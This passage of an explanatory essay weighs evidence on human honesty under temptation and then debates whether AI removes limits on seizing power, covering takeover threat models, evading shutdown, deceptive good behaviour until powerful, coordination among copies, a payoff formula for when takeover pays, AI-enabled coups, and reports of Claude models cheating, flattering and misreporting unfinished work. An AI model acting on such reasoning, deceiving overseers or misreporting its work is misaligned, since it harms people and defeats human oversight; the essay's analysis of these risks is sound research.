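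Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the result. Security cameras, bystanders and differences in lost-property laws between American states made no meaningful difference to the effect of money. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the cash, so employees weren't writing to the owner and keeping the money. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner mattered too, since employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is useful only to the owner.

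The limit on individual power can't explain these results. A clerk who wanted to keep $94 needed no helpers and had nobody to overpower.

The setting favoured honesty, though. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, suggests that the assistant set an example, since he had apparently found the wallet and decided not to keep it. Looking after lost property was also arguably part of the employees' job, and at least one stranger knew they had the wallet.

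Researchers have also argued about whether an email is a good measure of honesty. China had the lowest rate in the study, with employees reporting only 7% of the wallets without money. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment with 496 wallets in ten Chinese cities and checked whether they could get the wallets back. Employees emailed only 27.4% of the owners, according to *中国人诚信度排名垫底*, an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, but the team recovered about 78% of the wallets. Many employees who hadn't written had evidently kept the wallet safe. But returning a wallet when someone comes for it is an easier test of honesty than writing to a stranger unprompted.

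Three of the original researchers, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, replied in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* that the Chinese team had reproduced their main finding, since employees again sent more emails about wallets with money. Among recovered wallets that had held money, some of the money was missing from 13% when the recipient had not emailed and 5% when the recipient had, a difference that chance could explain. The Chinese team had also found that wallets with money were less likely to come back complete. But money can't be stolen from a wallet that has none, so this comparison would tend to make money appear to reduce honesty even if it had no effect. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the Chinese study as the only replication of *Civic honesty around the globe* and classes its outcome as mixed.

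A later experiment replaced the email address with a code that opened WeChat, the messaging app most Chinese people use. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs...*, handed in 660 wallets without money in Shanghai and Beijing, and employees reported 59.3% of them. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the earlier 7%, because the experiments differed in several ways. They also found that Chinese respondents in an online survey were more likely to suspect a scam when a wallet held no money than when it held a lot. Money might therefore encourage honesty partly by reducing suspicion, and some employees who ignored a wallet without money may have been wary of it.

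Dice experiments avoid several of these problems because only the participant knows the truth. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays more for higher numbers. No one can prove that a particular report is false, but a large honest group would report each number about equally often. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, some using coins instead of dice, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries.

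All the reports were put on one scale, where 0 is the average for honest people and 1 means that everyone claims the top prize. The actual average was 0.234. On a six-sided die, this corresponds to an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 for honest people and 6 for people who always claim the maximum. Participants therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a coin, the same score means about 62% of participants claim to have won. If nobody who won pretends to have lost, about 23% of the losers are lying.

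The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and participants lied about as much at the top of this range as at the bottom. They also lied about as much after many rounds as in the first. Even in the countries with the most lying, participants gave up about half of the possible gain.

Some of this honesty may still come from concern for reputation. Participants reported a 5 more often than expected by chance, although a 6 paid more. Abeler and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought a 6 would look suspicious, or may not have wanted to report a number too far from the true one. The experiments also tested lying more than betrayal, since the money came from a research budget and no friend or employer lost anything.

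Averages matter less for a job in which one betrayal would be ruinous. In experiments with repeated coin flips, fewer than 1 in 20 participants claimed to have won every time. If the true figure is close to 1 in 20, a group of 100 people would include about five who take everything they can. That is a far higher rate than the 1 in 1,000 people willing to betray others in the earlier example, although many people who would lie about a coin flip would never steal from an employer.

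### When punishment begins or power grows

For years, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York park illegally and ignore the fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare diplomats from 149 countries. The diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002. This was a betrayal, though a very small one, because they were using an official privilege for private gain.

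Kuwait's mission averaged 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, Egypt's 141 and Nigeria's 59. Norway, Sweden, Canada and Britain averaged 0.0. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption generally left more tickets unpaid. After allowing for the size of each mission, Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's would reduce unpaid tickets by about 80%. But the pattern has many exceptions. Kuwait had a fairly good score, while Colombia had a poor one and its 16 diplomats left no tickets unpaid.

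The Norwegians may have behaved well because they feared trouble at home, but Fisman and Miguel found little evidence of this. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, most of them about the general problem rather than diplomats from the outlet's own country. They also found no sign that diplomats who collected parking tickets early left New York sooner. They admit that neither result is conclusive. *Cultures of Corruption* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, reported that diplomats from countries with less favourable views of the United States committed more violations. Fisman and Miguel stopped emphasising this result because it did not hold up under a different statistical method.

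In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to remove diplomatic number plates from cars with several unpaid tickets. The number of unpaid tickets fell by about 98%, and Egypt's average dropped from 141 to 0.33. The estimated fall is still more than 90% when paid tickets are counted too, so the drop wasn't just due to diplomats starting to pay their fines. Unpaid tickets had already dropped after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so comparing the whole periods before and after October 2002 probably overstates the effect a little.

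Diplomats also collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional rise was steepest among those from countries with little corruption, who started from a very low level, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel tracked individual diplomats. Nearly all of the rise in the low-corruption group came before the crackdown. Some of these diplomats had probably learned from experience that they would not be punished. If so, their first months were clean partly because they had not yet learned this, and a short clean record can make someone look more honest than they are.

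Diplomatic immunity removed the punishment but gave diplomats no extra power over anyone. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied how much power people had. They randomly chose 162 of 478 business students at a Swiss university to be leaders. Each leader decided how to share money with either one or three followers. The followers had no say and did not know who their leader was. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders also had a more selfish option, which gave them 150 points and reduced the followers' total by 180.

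The researchers estimate that a leader with one follower and no extra option had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. Adding either two followers or the extra option raised the chance to about 60%, and adding both raised it to 78%.

A second experiment, with 168 leaders, tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% picked the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions. Partway through, the researchers gave 72 of them more followers, and later also let them choose the more selfish option. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness in the vote, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose selfishly in the last ten decisions, compared with only 19% of those who gained power.

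Participants who scored high for honesty on a personality test made fewer selfish choices at first, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected others. Power had a stronger effect on people with more testosterone. In a later paper on testosterone and power, Mead (2018) points out that not everyone misuses power, and the 19% who did not misuse it are an example.

Power may not have changed anyone's character in these experiments. In the second experiment, when a leader with three followers chose the ordinary selfish option, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, so the leader could reasonably think he was doing less harm to any one person. The more selfish option tripled the possible gain. It also made two of the four choices selfish, rather than one of three, so a leader who chose at random would have looked more corrupt. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that each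 follower was harmed less, but compare this to a politician who steals a little from every taxpayer. The exact cause may not matter much to someone deciding whom to promote, because a more powerful job usually brings larger temptations and more distant victims.

Random selection helps the experiments isolate the effect of power but makes them less like real life. People usually seek high office, and those who want it most may be more willing to abuse it, but voters and employers may reject some of the worst candidates. Real leaders could therefore be better or worse than these students.

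### From small sums to lasting control

Clerks reported about half of the wallets with money, and dice players passed up most of what they could have gained by lying. If only weakness and fear restrained people, nearly every clerk would have ignored the wallets and nearly every player would have claimed the top prize. Good character therefore explains part of why people can trust one another, and the argument is wrong to rule it out. But many diplomats and student leaders behaved differently when the penalties or temptations changed, which a perfectly trustworthy person would not do.

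The stakes in these studies were small. The fullest wallet held $94, a lie about a die or coin earned at most $50, most parking fines were $55, and no leader in the second experiment took home more than about $98. Repeated offences could add up, since 249 tickets a year at $55 each come to about $13,700, but leaving them unpaid gives no one control over the city. None of the studies shows how people would act if they could seize lasting control of a company or a country.

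The trends within the studies can't fill this gap. In the wallet experiment, a sevenfold increase in the money, from $13.45 to $94.15, raised the reporting rate by 11 percentage points. If every further sevenfold increase did the same, everyone would report a wallet with about $13,000 in it, which seems unlikely. Cohn and colleagues think that a larger sum increases both the temptation and the discomfort of feeling like a thief, and that the discomfort sometimes outweighs the temptation. In the dice studies, lying stayed about the same for gains of up to $50, but a gain of $5 million would be 100,000 times larger.

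Seizing control may also feel different from stealing. Unlike a clerk who keeps a wallet, a general can easily believe that he is acting for others' benefit because the country needs him, so the aversion to feeling like a thief would do little to stop him. Concern for reputation may have restrained some of the dice players, but someone who expects to rule for life has less reason to care about it.

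Researchers can't run the experiment that would settle the question. Offering a million dollars each to 1,000 people could cost a billion dollars, and no ethics committee would let anyone put a country at risk. Real betrayals on record involve much larger stakes, but the records leave out most of the people who had the same opportunity and didn't take it. The fraud survey, for example, covered executives who stole but not those who could have stolen as much and chose not to. By the rule of three, showing that at most 1 in 1,000 people would seize lasting control would require about 3,000 people who had a real chance to do so and all declined.

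## Arguments over whether AI removes the limit

Almost nobody gets a chance to seize lasting control of a country, but researchers who worry about AI think that AI systems might. They define a takeover as an AI system, or a group of people using one, gaining control that the rest of society cannot reverse. A single AI might take over by being far more capable than people, and AIs of ordinary human ability might do so by becoming too numerous to resist. A human leader might also take over by replacing soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, with obedient AIs.

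### Abilities far above everyone else's

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI that plans ahead has some reason to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. One objection is that people plan ahead too, and most never try to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that this depends partly on their circumstances. Their abilities are close to those of their peers, laws and social pressure constrain them, and many ways of gaining power would violate their ethics. For example, most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort probably wouldn't be worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

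Carlsmith describes a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The company pays him for his work and keeps him out of its bank account. This can work even if Bob doesn't care about the company, as long as he can't get into the account or expects to be caught if he does. If he were a much better hacker, the same precautions might fail without anyone knowing. Greater ability can therefore make betrayal more harmful and more tempting, even if Bob's character never changes.

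Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make an extreme version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarizes their main argument as follows. Current training methods produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange motives that happened to earn high scores in training. People would find the world such an AI most wants nearly worthless. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could take over the world and get what it wants. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like the current ones, it will take over and create that world.

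Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They compare people today to an Aztec soldier watching the first Spanish ships arrive, who had no way of predicting guns. The comparison illustrates well how a weaker side can lose to something it has never imagined. But even with much better weapons, Cortés needed allies. He landed in 1519 with only about 500 soldiers, and when he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had tens of thousands of native allies and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. He found those allies among peoples who already hated the Aztecs, and a superintelligence might find human helpers in much the same way.

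Carlsmith mostly disputes what Yudkowsky and Soares say about motives. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous if it pursued them with enough power. But he thinks developers can aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, as a decent person rules out stealing before weighing the consequences. Such an AI wouldn't have to share human values exactly. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Modern AIs also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives.

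Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people. His reply also doesn't dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the limit on individual power. If an AI could take over but doesn't, everyone else depends on its trustworthiness for protection.

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, questions whether one AI would be that powerful. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that people owe most of their success to knowledge and tools that many others built up, so being cleverer than any individual is far from enough to make an AI stronger than a civilisation. Groups such as large corporations already have abilities far beyond any individual's, like designing an airliner, and their aims may conflict with everyone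 else's. Grace argues that if superhuman ability and imperfect goals were enough for catastrophe, corporations should already have caused one.

One corporation, the East India Company, did take over a large part of the world. In the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army about twice the size of Britain's. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and many of them rebelled in 1857, after which the British government took control of India from the company. So Grace's comparison is reassuring mainly about organisations whose members can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI doesn't need employees in the same way, and it may work much faster than a committee.

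Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate what a system can do from its power to change the world. An AI gains power when people connect it to bank accounts, factories or weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to make these connections over decades, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that nobody would give an AI an important job until it had worked reliably in less important ones. Engineers could also monitor it, restrict its permissions and add automatic cut-offs, as they do with other machines.

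This argument defends track-record trust, and it has the usual weakness that an AI might behave well only until it got an important job. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. Their expectation of slow adoption is also more convincing for some activities than others. A hospital may take many years to let an AI run a ward, but programmers gave AI systems access to their companies' code within a few years.

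### When takeover wouldn't pay

An AI that could take over might still do better by leaving things as they are. Matthew Barnett made this argument in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a series of posts he began in 2020, and in the discussion under a later essay by Carlsmith. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In his view, an AI can choose between stealing everything and getting very rich through trade, compromise and law. As takeover becomes easier, an AI would lose less by attempting it, but may also gain less compared with compromise. An AI that expected takeover to leave it even slightly worse off might decide against it.

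Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at T, after subtracting the costs, a failed attempt at F, and the best peaceful alternative at B. If it thinks an attempt would succeed with probability p, trying is worthwhile only when

pT + (1 − p)F > B, or p > (B − F)/(T − F).

If T is 100, F is 0 and B is 50, the AI has reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success, p, is above 50%. If it could get 99 peacefully, p would have to be above 99%. For an ordinary person p is practically zero, so even someone who would love to rule the world has no reason to try. For an AI that could take over almost at will, p is close to 1, so its restraint depends on whether B is at least about as large as T.

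In the essay that Barnett was discussing, Carlsmith wrote that classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy. If an AI might well fail, its decision also depends on how bad failure would be for it and how good its peaceful alternatives are. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, suggests training AIs to dislike risk. A risk-averse AI would prefer a guaranteed modest payment to a gamble on ruling the world, much as citizens of rich democracies rarely rebel because they have too much to lose. This could help a great deal with AIs of middling power, but it would do little to restrain an AI that was certain of winning, since that AI wouldn't be gambling. In either case, people would have to be willing to pay what they had promised.

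Barnett also uses himself as evidence. He doesn't fully share his values with almost anyone on Earth, but the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. If powerful agents always overthrew those who disagreed with them, he argues, history would contain far more attempts. The rest of the world could overpower one man, but it consists of billions of people rather than a single agent. Each of them is weak alone and benefits from rules that protect weak individuals. Hart's explanation of why people accept such rules fits Barnett's case well, but it would not apply to an AI that didn't need that protection.

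An economic theorem seems to support Barnett. It shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

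Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks people apply it too widely. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. He points out that the Europeans who reached America didn't necessarily value the inhabitants' labour more than their land. Strong countries do leave some weak ones alone, such as Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. But other governments would object to an invasion, so Costa Rica's survival doesn't show how a power that feared nobody would treat it.

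Another participant in the discussion with Barnett objected that AIs might gain control without breaking the law, for example by persuading people to adopt an ideology that served the AIs, or by lobbying politicians to legalise a ruinous form of pollution. Barnett granted that his argument didn't cover people handing over control peacefully and lawfully, but said he found this much less worrying than a violent takeover. Whether he is right depends largely on what the AIs then do. If people couldn't reverse the handover, they would have no way to contain a later betrayal.

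### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that an AI takeover doesn't require superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one can use the same computers to run a very large number of copies.

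Karnofsky assumes that training would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used in training could run

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies for a year.

That many copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they already had, so their number might soon reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

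The figure depends on assumptions about a system that did not exist. He adapted them from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power future AI would need, partly by comparing it with the human brain, and he assumed that the system would arrive in about 2036. At 2021 prices of about $1 for 10¹⁷ operations, the training run would have cost $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. If training took a hundred times less computing power but running a copy took as much as before, there would be about three million copies.

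The same method gives a much smaller number for a real model. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At ten tokens a second, faster than people usually talk, a copy needs about 8 × 10¹² operations per second. The computation used to train the model could run about 150,000 copies for a year.

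But Meta used at most 16,000 chips for that training run, and the largest AI companies now have far more. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have well over a million running by the end of the year. If a company had a million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and used a tenth of that capacity effectively, it could run about 12 million copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 at once. That is nearly six times the size of the US armed forces, and the copies could work around the clock. This estimate is rough, because companies rarely publish the size of their best models and customers are already using most of the chips.

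Running many copies of an AI would not automatically give it much power. Hundreds of millions of copies doing office work could design medicines and machines, but somebody would still have to run clinical trials, build factories and persuade regulators. Rival governments would probably see a company with that many AI workers as a military threat and act before it could use them all.

People could also try to turn the computers off. Karnofsky thinks the AIs could find ways around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them or by pretending to still do the company's work. They could also behave well while their numbers grew, until they could win together. He admits that these scenarios are speculative. Because he assumes for the sake of argument that AIs everywhere coordinate to overthrow humanity, his calculation addresses whether they could win but not whether they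 would try.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, gave a reason to take the assumption seriously in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He expects that one to five companies will each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. There would then be only about ten distinct minds, whose values would determine what robot armies did and what people read on their phones. He thinks this concentration is likely because large training runs and data centres have a big advantage over small ones.

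Kokotajlo is right that a million copies of an AI don't bring a million independent sets of values, but shared values don't always lead to cooperation. Copies with the same goal for the world are allies, but if each seeks money for itself, they are rivals. The copies may also have different instructions and information. Experiments are needed to find out how alike they are in practice.

His remedy is for everyone to vote on what values the ten minds should have. The result might include rights and a share of the profits for every human. Many people would then have some control over a few minds, but only if developers knew how to give an AI the values voters chose. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that nobody yet knew how to do this. If developers learned, he added, the companies' chief executives would by default choose the values, which he also found terrifying.

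### Rival AIs as a balance of power

One objection is that if many companies and governments have powerful AIs, each might stop the others from taking over. Karnofsky considers this reasonable for many stories about new military technology, but he doesn't think it holds when the AIs have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with one another. In that case, he thinks the outcome depends on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with those of humans, regardless of which company owns which AI.

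He doesn't show that the AIs would cooperate, however. AIs with different goals would have to agree on how to divide the winnings, and each might gain more by exposing the plot to grateful humans. Human plotters have the same problem, though armies have overcome it in many coups. The balance of power between AIs could also be weaker than it looks. Security staff at AI companies told Kokotajlo that Chinese spies had probably got into their systems already and could take what they wanted. If two rival governments ran copies of the same model, one of them stolen, each might be counting on its AI to oppose a system with the same motives.

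Even a real balance of power among AIs might not protect people, because rival AIs could hold one another in check, like the strong men in Hart's imagined world, without any caring much about human interests.

### Ten thousand fast workers

An exchange in *rohinmshah's shortform* concerns how much a workforce of AIs would differ from a large company. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, wrote that he thinks of using AI for safety research much as he thinks of hiring people. A new employee may be disruptive or produce bad work that looks good, and a manager has to guard against both. Shah added that the risks are more severe with AI, but that this doesn't change his general approach.

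Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine a growing nonprofit hiring ten thousand copies of one person who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. The founders want to stay in charge until they choose to retire. If they put some of the copies in the personnel department and those copies turn out to be bad, the copies can hire more like themselves, change the organisation's culture and eventually force the founders out.

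Shah replied that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, is already in a fairly similar position. Shah said he would be much more optimistic if AI were only going to be that powerful. The comparison holds up well for the amount of work, since ten thousand workers at 50 times normal speed do the work of 500,000, and Google's parent company has nearly 200,000 employees. Pichai can't personally check what they all do, and many of them understand their own work better than he does.

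The comparison with Google holds up less well when someone has to stop a betrayal. Google's employees think at the same speed as the police, courts and journalists who might investigate them. A worker who thinks 50 times faster does 400 hours of thinking in an eight-hour night, or ten ordinary working weeks. Shah mildly disagreed that this matters much more than having 100 times as many staff, and for routine work he may be right. Google's employees also differ from one another, so a secret plan to remove Pichai would probably reach someone who disliked it. Ten thousand copies of one person might all go along with it, as the accomplice calculation suggests.

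They also disagreed about how badly AIs already behave. Kokotajlo listed faults of Anthropic's Claude models, such as cheating on tasks, flattering users and reporting unfinished work as finished. He thought a person who behaved this way would have been fired by now. Shah answered that human employees do all of these things and are better at not getting caught. Another participant pointed out that Claude, unlike many people, doesn't spend its working day thinking about its next promotion, and that developers can partly read its reasoning. Shah agreed that the conduct of AIs so far is weak evidence about whether later ones will scheme, because the existing ones were not yet very capable.

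Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed partly about what counts as a disaster. Organisations often drift away from their founders' aims, and Kokotajlo thought fast AIs would make this much worse. Shah agreed that drift happens but didn't regard it as a massive risk. If copies of an AI ruin one nonprofit, the founders lose their life's work but everyone else carries on, so society has contained the betrayal. Kokotajlo was more worried that companies would delegate the design of future AIs to copies like these, and that one bad decision would then spread to every later system.

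Shah accepts that safety methods must eventually carry over from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can. He thinks this step will be much smaller than the jump from Google's Gemini 3 to superintelligence, because developers can keep forecasting and fixing problems as they go. That is a good answer to faults that grow gradually, but not to an AI that was waiting until it could take over. Developers might not survive that mistake well enough to learn from it.

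### Leaders who no longer need helpers

Humans could also use AI to escape the limit on their own power, in which case an AI that never disobeys is the most dangerous kind. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". La Boétie's tyrant depended on six hundred officials, any of whom might turn on him. If those officials were all copies of one obedient model, he would have to worry only about the few people who could change its instructions.

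Anthropic discusses this danger in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic argues that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work.

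*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI might remove the limit. A head of state could replace human soldiers with machines that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and if the army later used that model to design its own systems, those systems might inherit the loyalty without anyone noticing. A small group with sole access to a model far better than any other could use it to plan a coup or break into military computers.

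Leaders would still need people for some time to repair power lines and make chips. Kokotajlo expects that superintelligent AIs would at first pay millions of people to build things, coaching unskilled workers through each step by phone, and would later convert car factories to make robots. These workers could refuse, but they would be easy to replace and might not know what they were building. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow is a stronger reason for hope, since a country that automates its army over decades has time to decide whom the machines should obey.

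Anthropic's remedy is to ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always required, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is meant only to refuse, not to fight the plotters, so the remedy doesn't require giving it extra power. As in the accomplice calculation, copies of Claude that all refused would be a bigger obstacle to a plotter than officials who decide one by one.

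A plotter could still disguise the request or use another company's model. Claude would also have to recognise that a seizure of power was illegitimate. Anthropic suggests considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These tests are sensible, but a leader who had already captured the courts could pass some of them, and human soldiers have often obeyed such leaders.

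The more serious weakness is that whoever controls the training can change the disposition. A soldier's conscience comes from parents, teachers, friends and perhaps a church, and no general can rewrite it overnight in every soldier at once. Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so the instruction that Claude should refuse even Anthropic lasts only as long as the company's leaders keep it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also recommend outside controls. They want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, several groups to share access to the most powerful systems, and armies to use AIs from more than one developer. Using several developers works like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, and it too would help less if the systems shared the same faults.

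Foreign armies stopped Hitler because his helpers never controlled the whole world. One country with superintelligent AI might be able to overpower all the others, and Davidson considers what weaker countries could do in *Tom Davidson's shortform*. He thinks middle powers, which have substantial economies and armies but can't match the United States, should first demand that it slow down. If the United States won't, they should ask it to design any superintelligence to refuse to crush them. Davidson argues that the United States might give up little by agreeing, since it could still become as rich as it liked. But the other countries would need some way to check how American developers had trained the model and every replacement.

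## Tests of AI against groups of people, and of how alike its copies behave

Davidson's middle powers would need a promise of restraint only if a superintelligence could outthink everyone working against it. Nobody can test this yet, but chess players have tried something similar by having one champion play against a crowd.

### One champion against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The crowd voted on each move and played the one with the most votes, even if it fell short of a majority. Four talented young players recommended moves, and anyone could argue about them on a public forum or consult a chess program. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

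Almost everyone in the crowd was a much weaker player than Kasparov, so the crowd's strength depended on finding and following good advice. From the 10th move to the 50th it always chose the recommendation of Irina Krush, who was 15. Krush collected other people's analysis, including that of Russian grandmasters, and kept track of which ideas had failed. At move 54 the crowd could still have drawn the game with a move that another adviser suggested. But the voters had come to trust Krush through her long record of good advice, and they chose her move instead. Later computer analysis showed that her recommendation, an honest mistake, led to a forced loss.

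Kasparov had advantages besides his skill. He sometimes consulted two other players, and he read the forum where his opponents discussed their plans. The crowd could hardly have kept him from reading it, because 50,000 strangers can't coordinate in secret. Governments trying to restrain an AI that could read their messages would have the same problem.

A crowd did better in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, the world number one. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that more than 143,000 people signed up on Chess.com and drew with him after 32 moves. The pieces on the back row started in random order, which made memorised openings much less useful. According to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw*, each side had 24 hours per move, and Chess.com had predicted an easy win for Carlsen.

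The crowd nearly lost despite having five coaches. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a blunder that would have given away a piece, and it came within 700 votes of being played. Players cast 508,000 votes during the game, or about 16,000 a move, so about one in nine registered players voted on a typical move. After the early near-miss, they became better organised and started checking for moves that would lose at once. Carlsen said that later in the game they "didn't give me a single chance".

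Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that other crowds have lost. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. No crowd in any of these games did better than a draw. This supports the point raised by Callicles's argument that people can combine their strength more readily than their intelligence. Thousands of weaker players roughly matched one champion only when they had strong advisers and a good way of sorting their ideas.

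Chess programs are now much stronger than any human champion, so a crowd without a program of its own would almost certainly lose to one. But chess removes most of the advantage of numbers. Kasparov's 50,000 opponents were not allowed to turn off his computer, and they had to share one set of pieces and make one move at a time.

### Ten thousand agents and a 90-year-old problem

In September 2026 a group of AI agents solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof 88 hours after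 the first of them started. Another model then spent 17 hours writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted a method he and a colleague had been using, and OpenAI denies this.

If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, about 270 each. Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win because there are so many of them depends on copies combining their work like this.

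People still did much of the organising. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone else had solved it, and they asked separate groups of agents to prove opposite answers. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used a coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to this one. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could draw on earlier mathematicians' work. Grace's point that people owe most of their success to accumulated knowledge applies to these agents too.

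A mathematical proof suits this method because it is easy to check and failed attempts cost little. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Thousands of agents fail, but Lean rejects their wrong proofs, and the equations stay the same while the others keep trying.

Now suppose each agent has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of seizing control of a power grid, and they try one at a time. If the first failure leads the engineers to repair the weakness and disconnect the agents, the group's chance of success is still 1 in 1,000, however many agents are waiting. The engineers may also do something no agent expected. Opponents can share information, change their defences and attack first, whereas a proof can't respond to the person looking for it.

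An AI could rehearse some parts of a takeover, though. It could practise breaking into a company on its own copy of the company's software, or try out a lie on another AI playing the victim. These steps are almost as easy to check as a proof. It is much harder to rehearse how a whole society would react, especially to something that has never happened before.

### Consistency on easy questions

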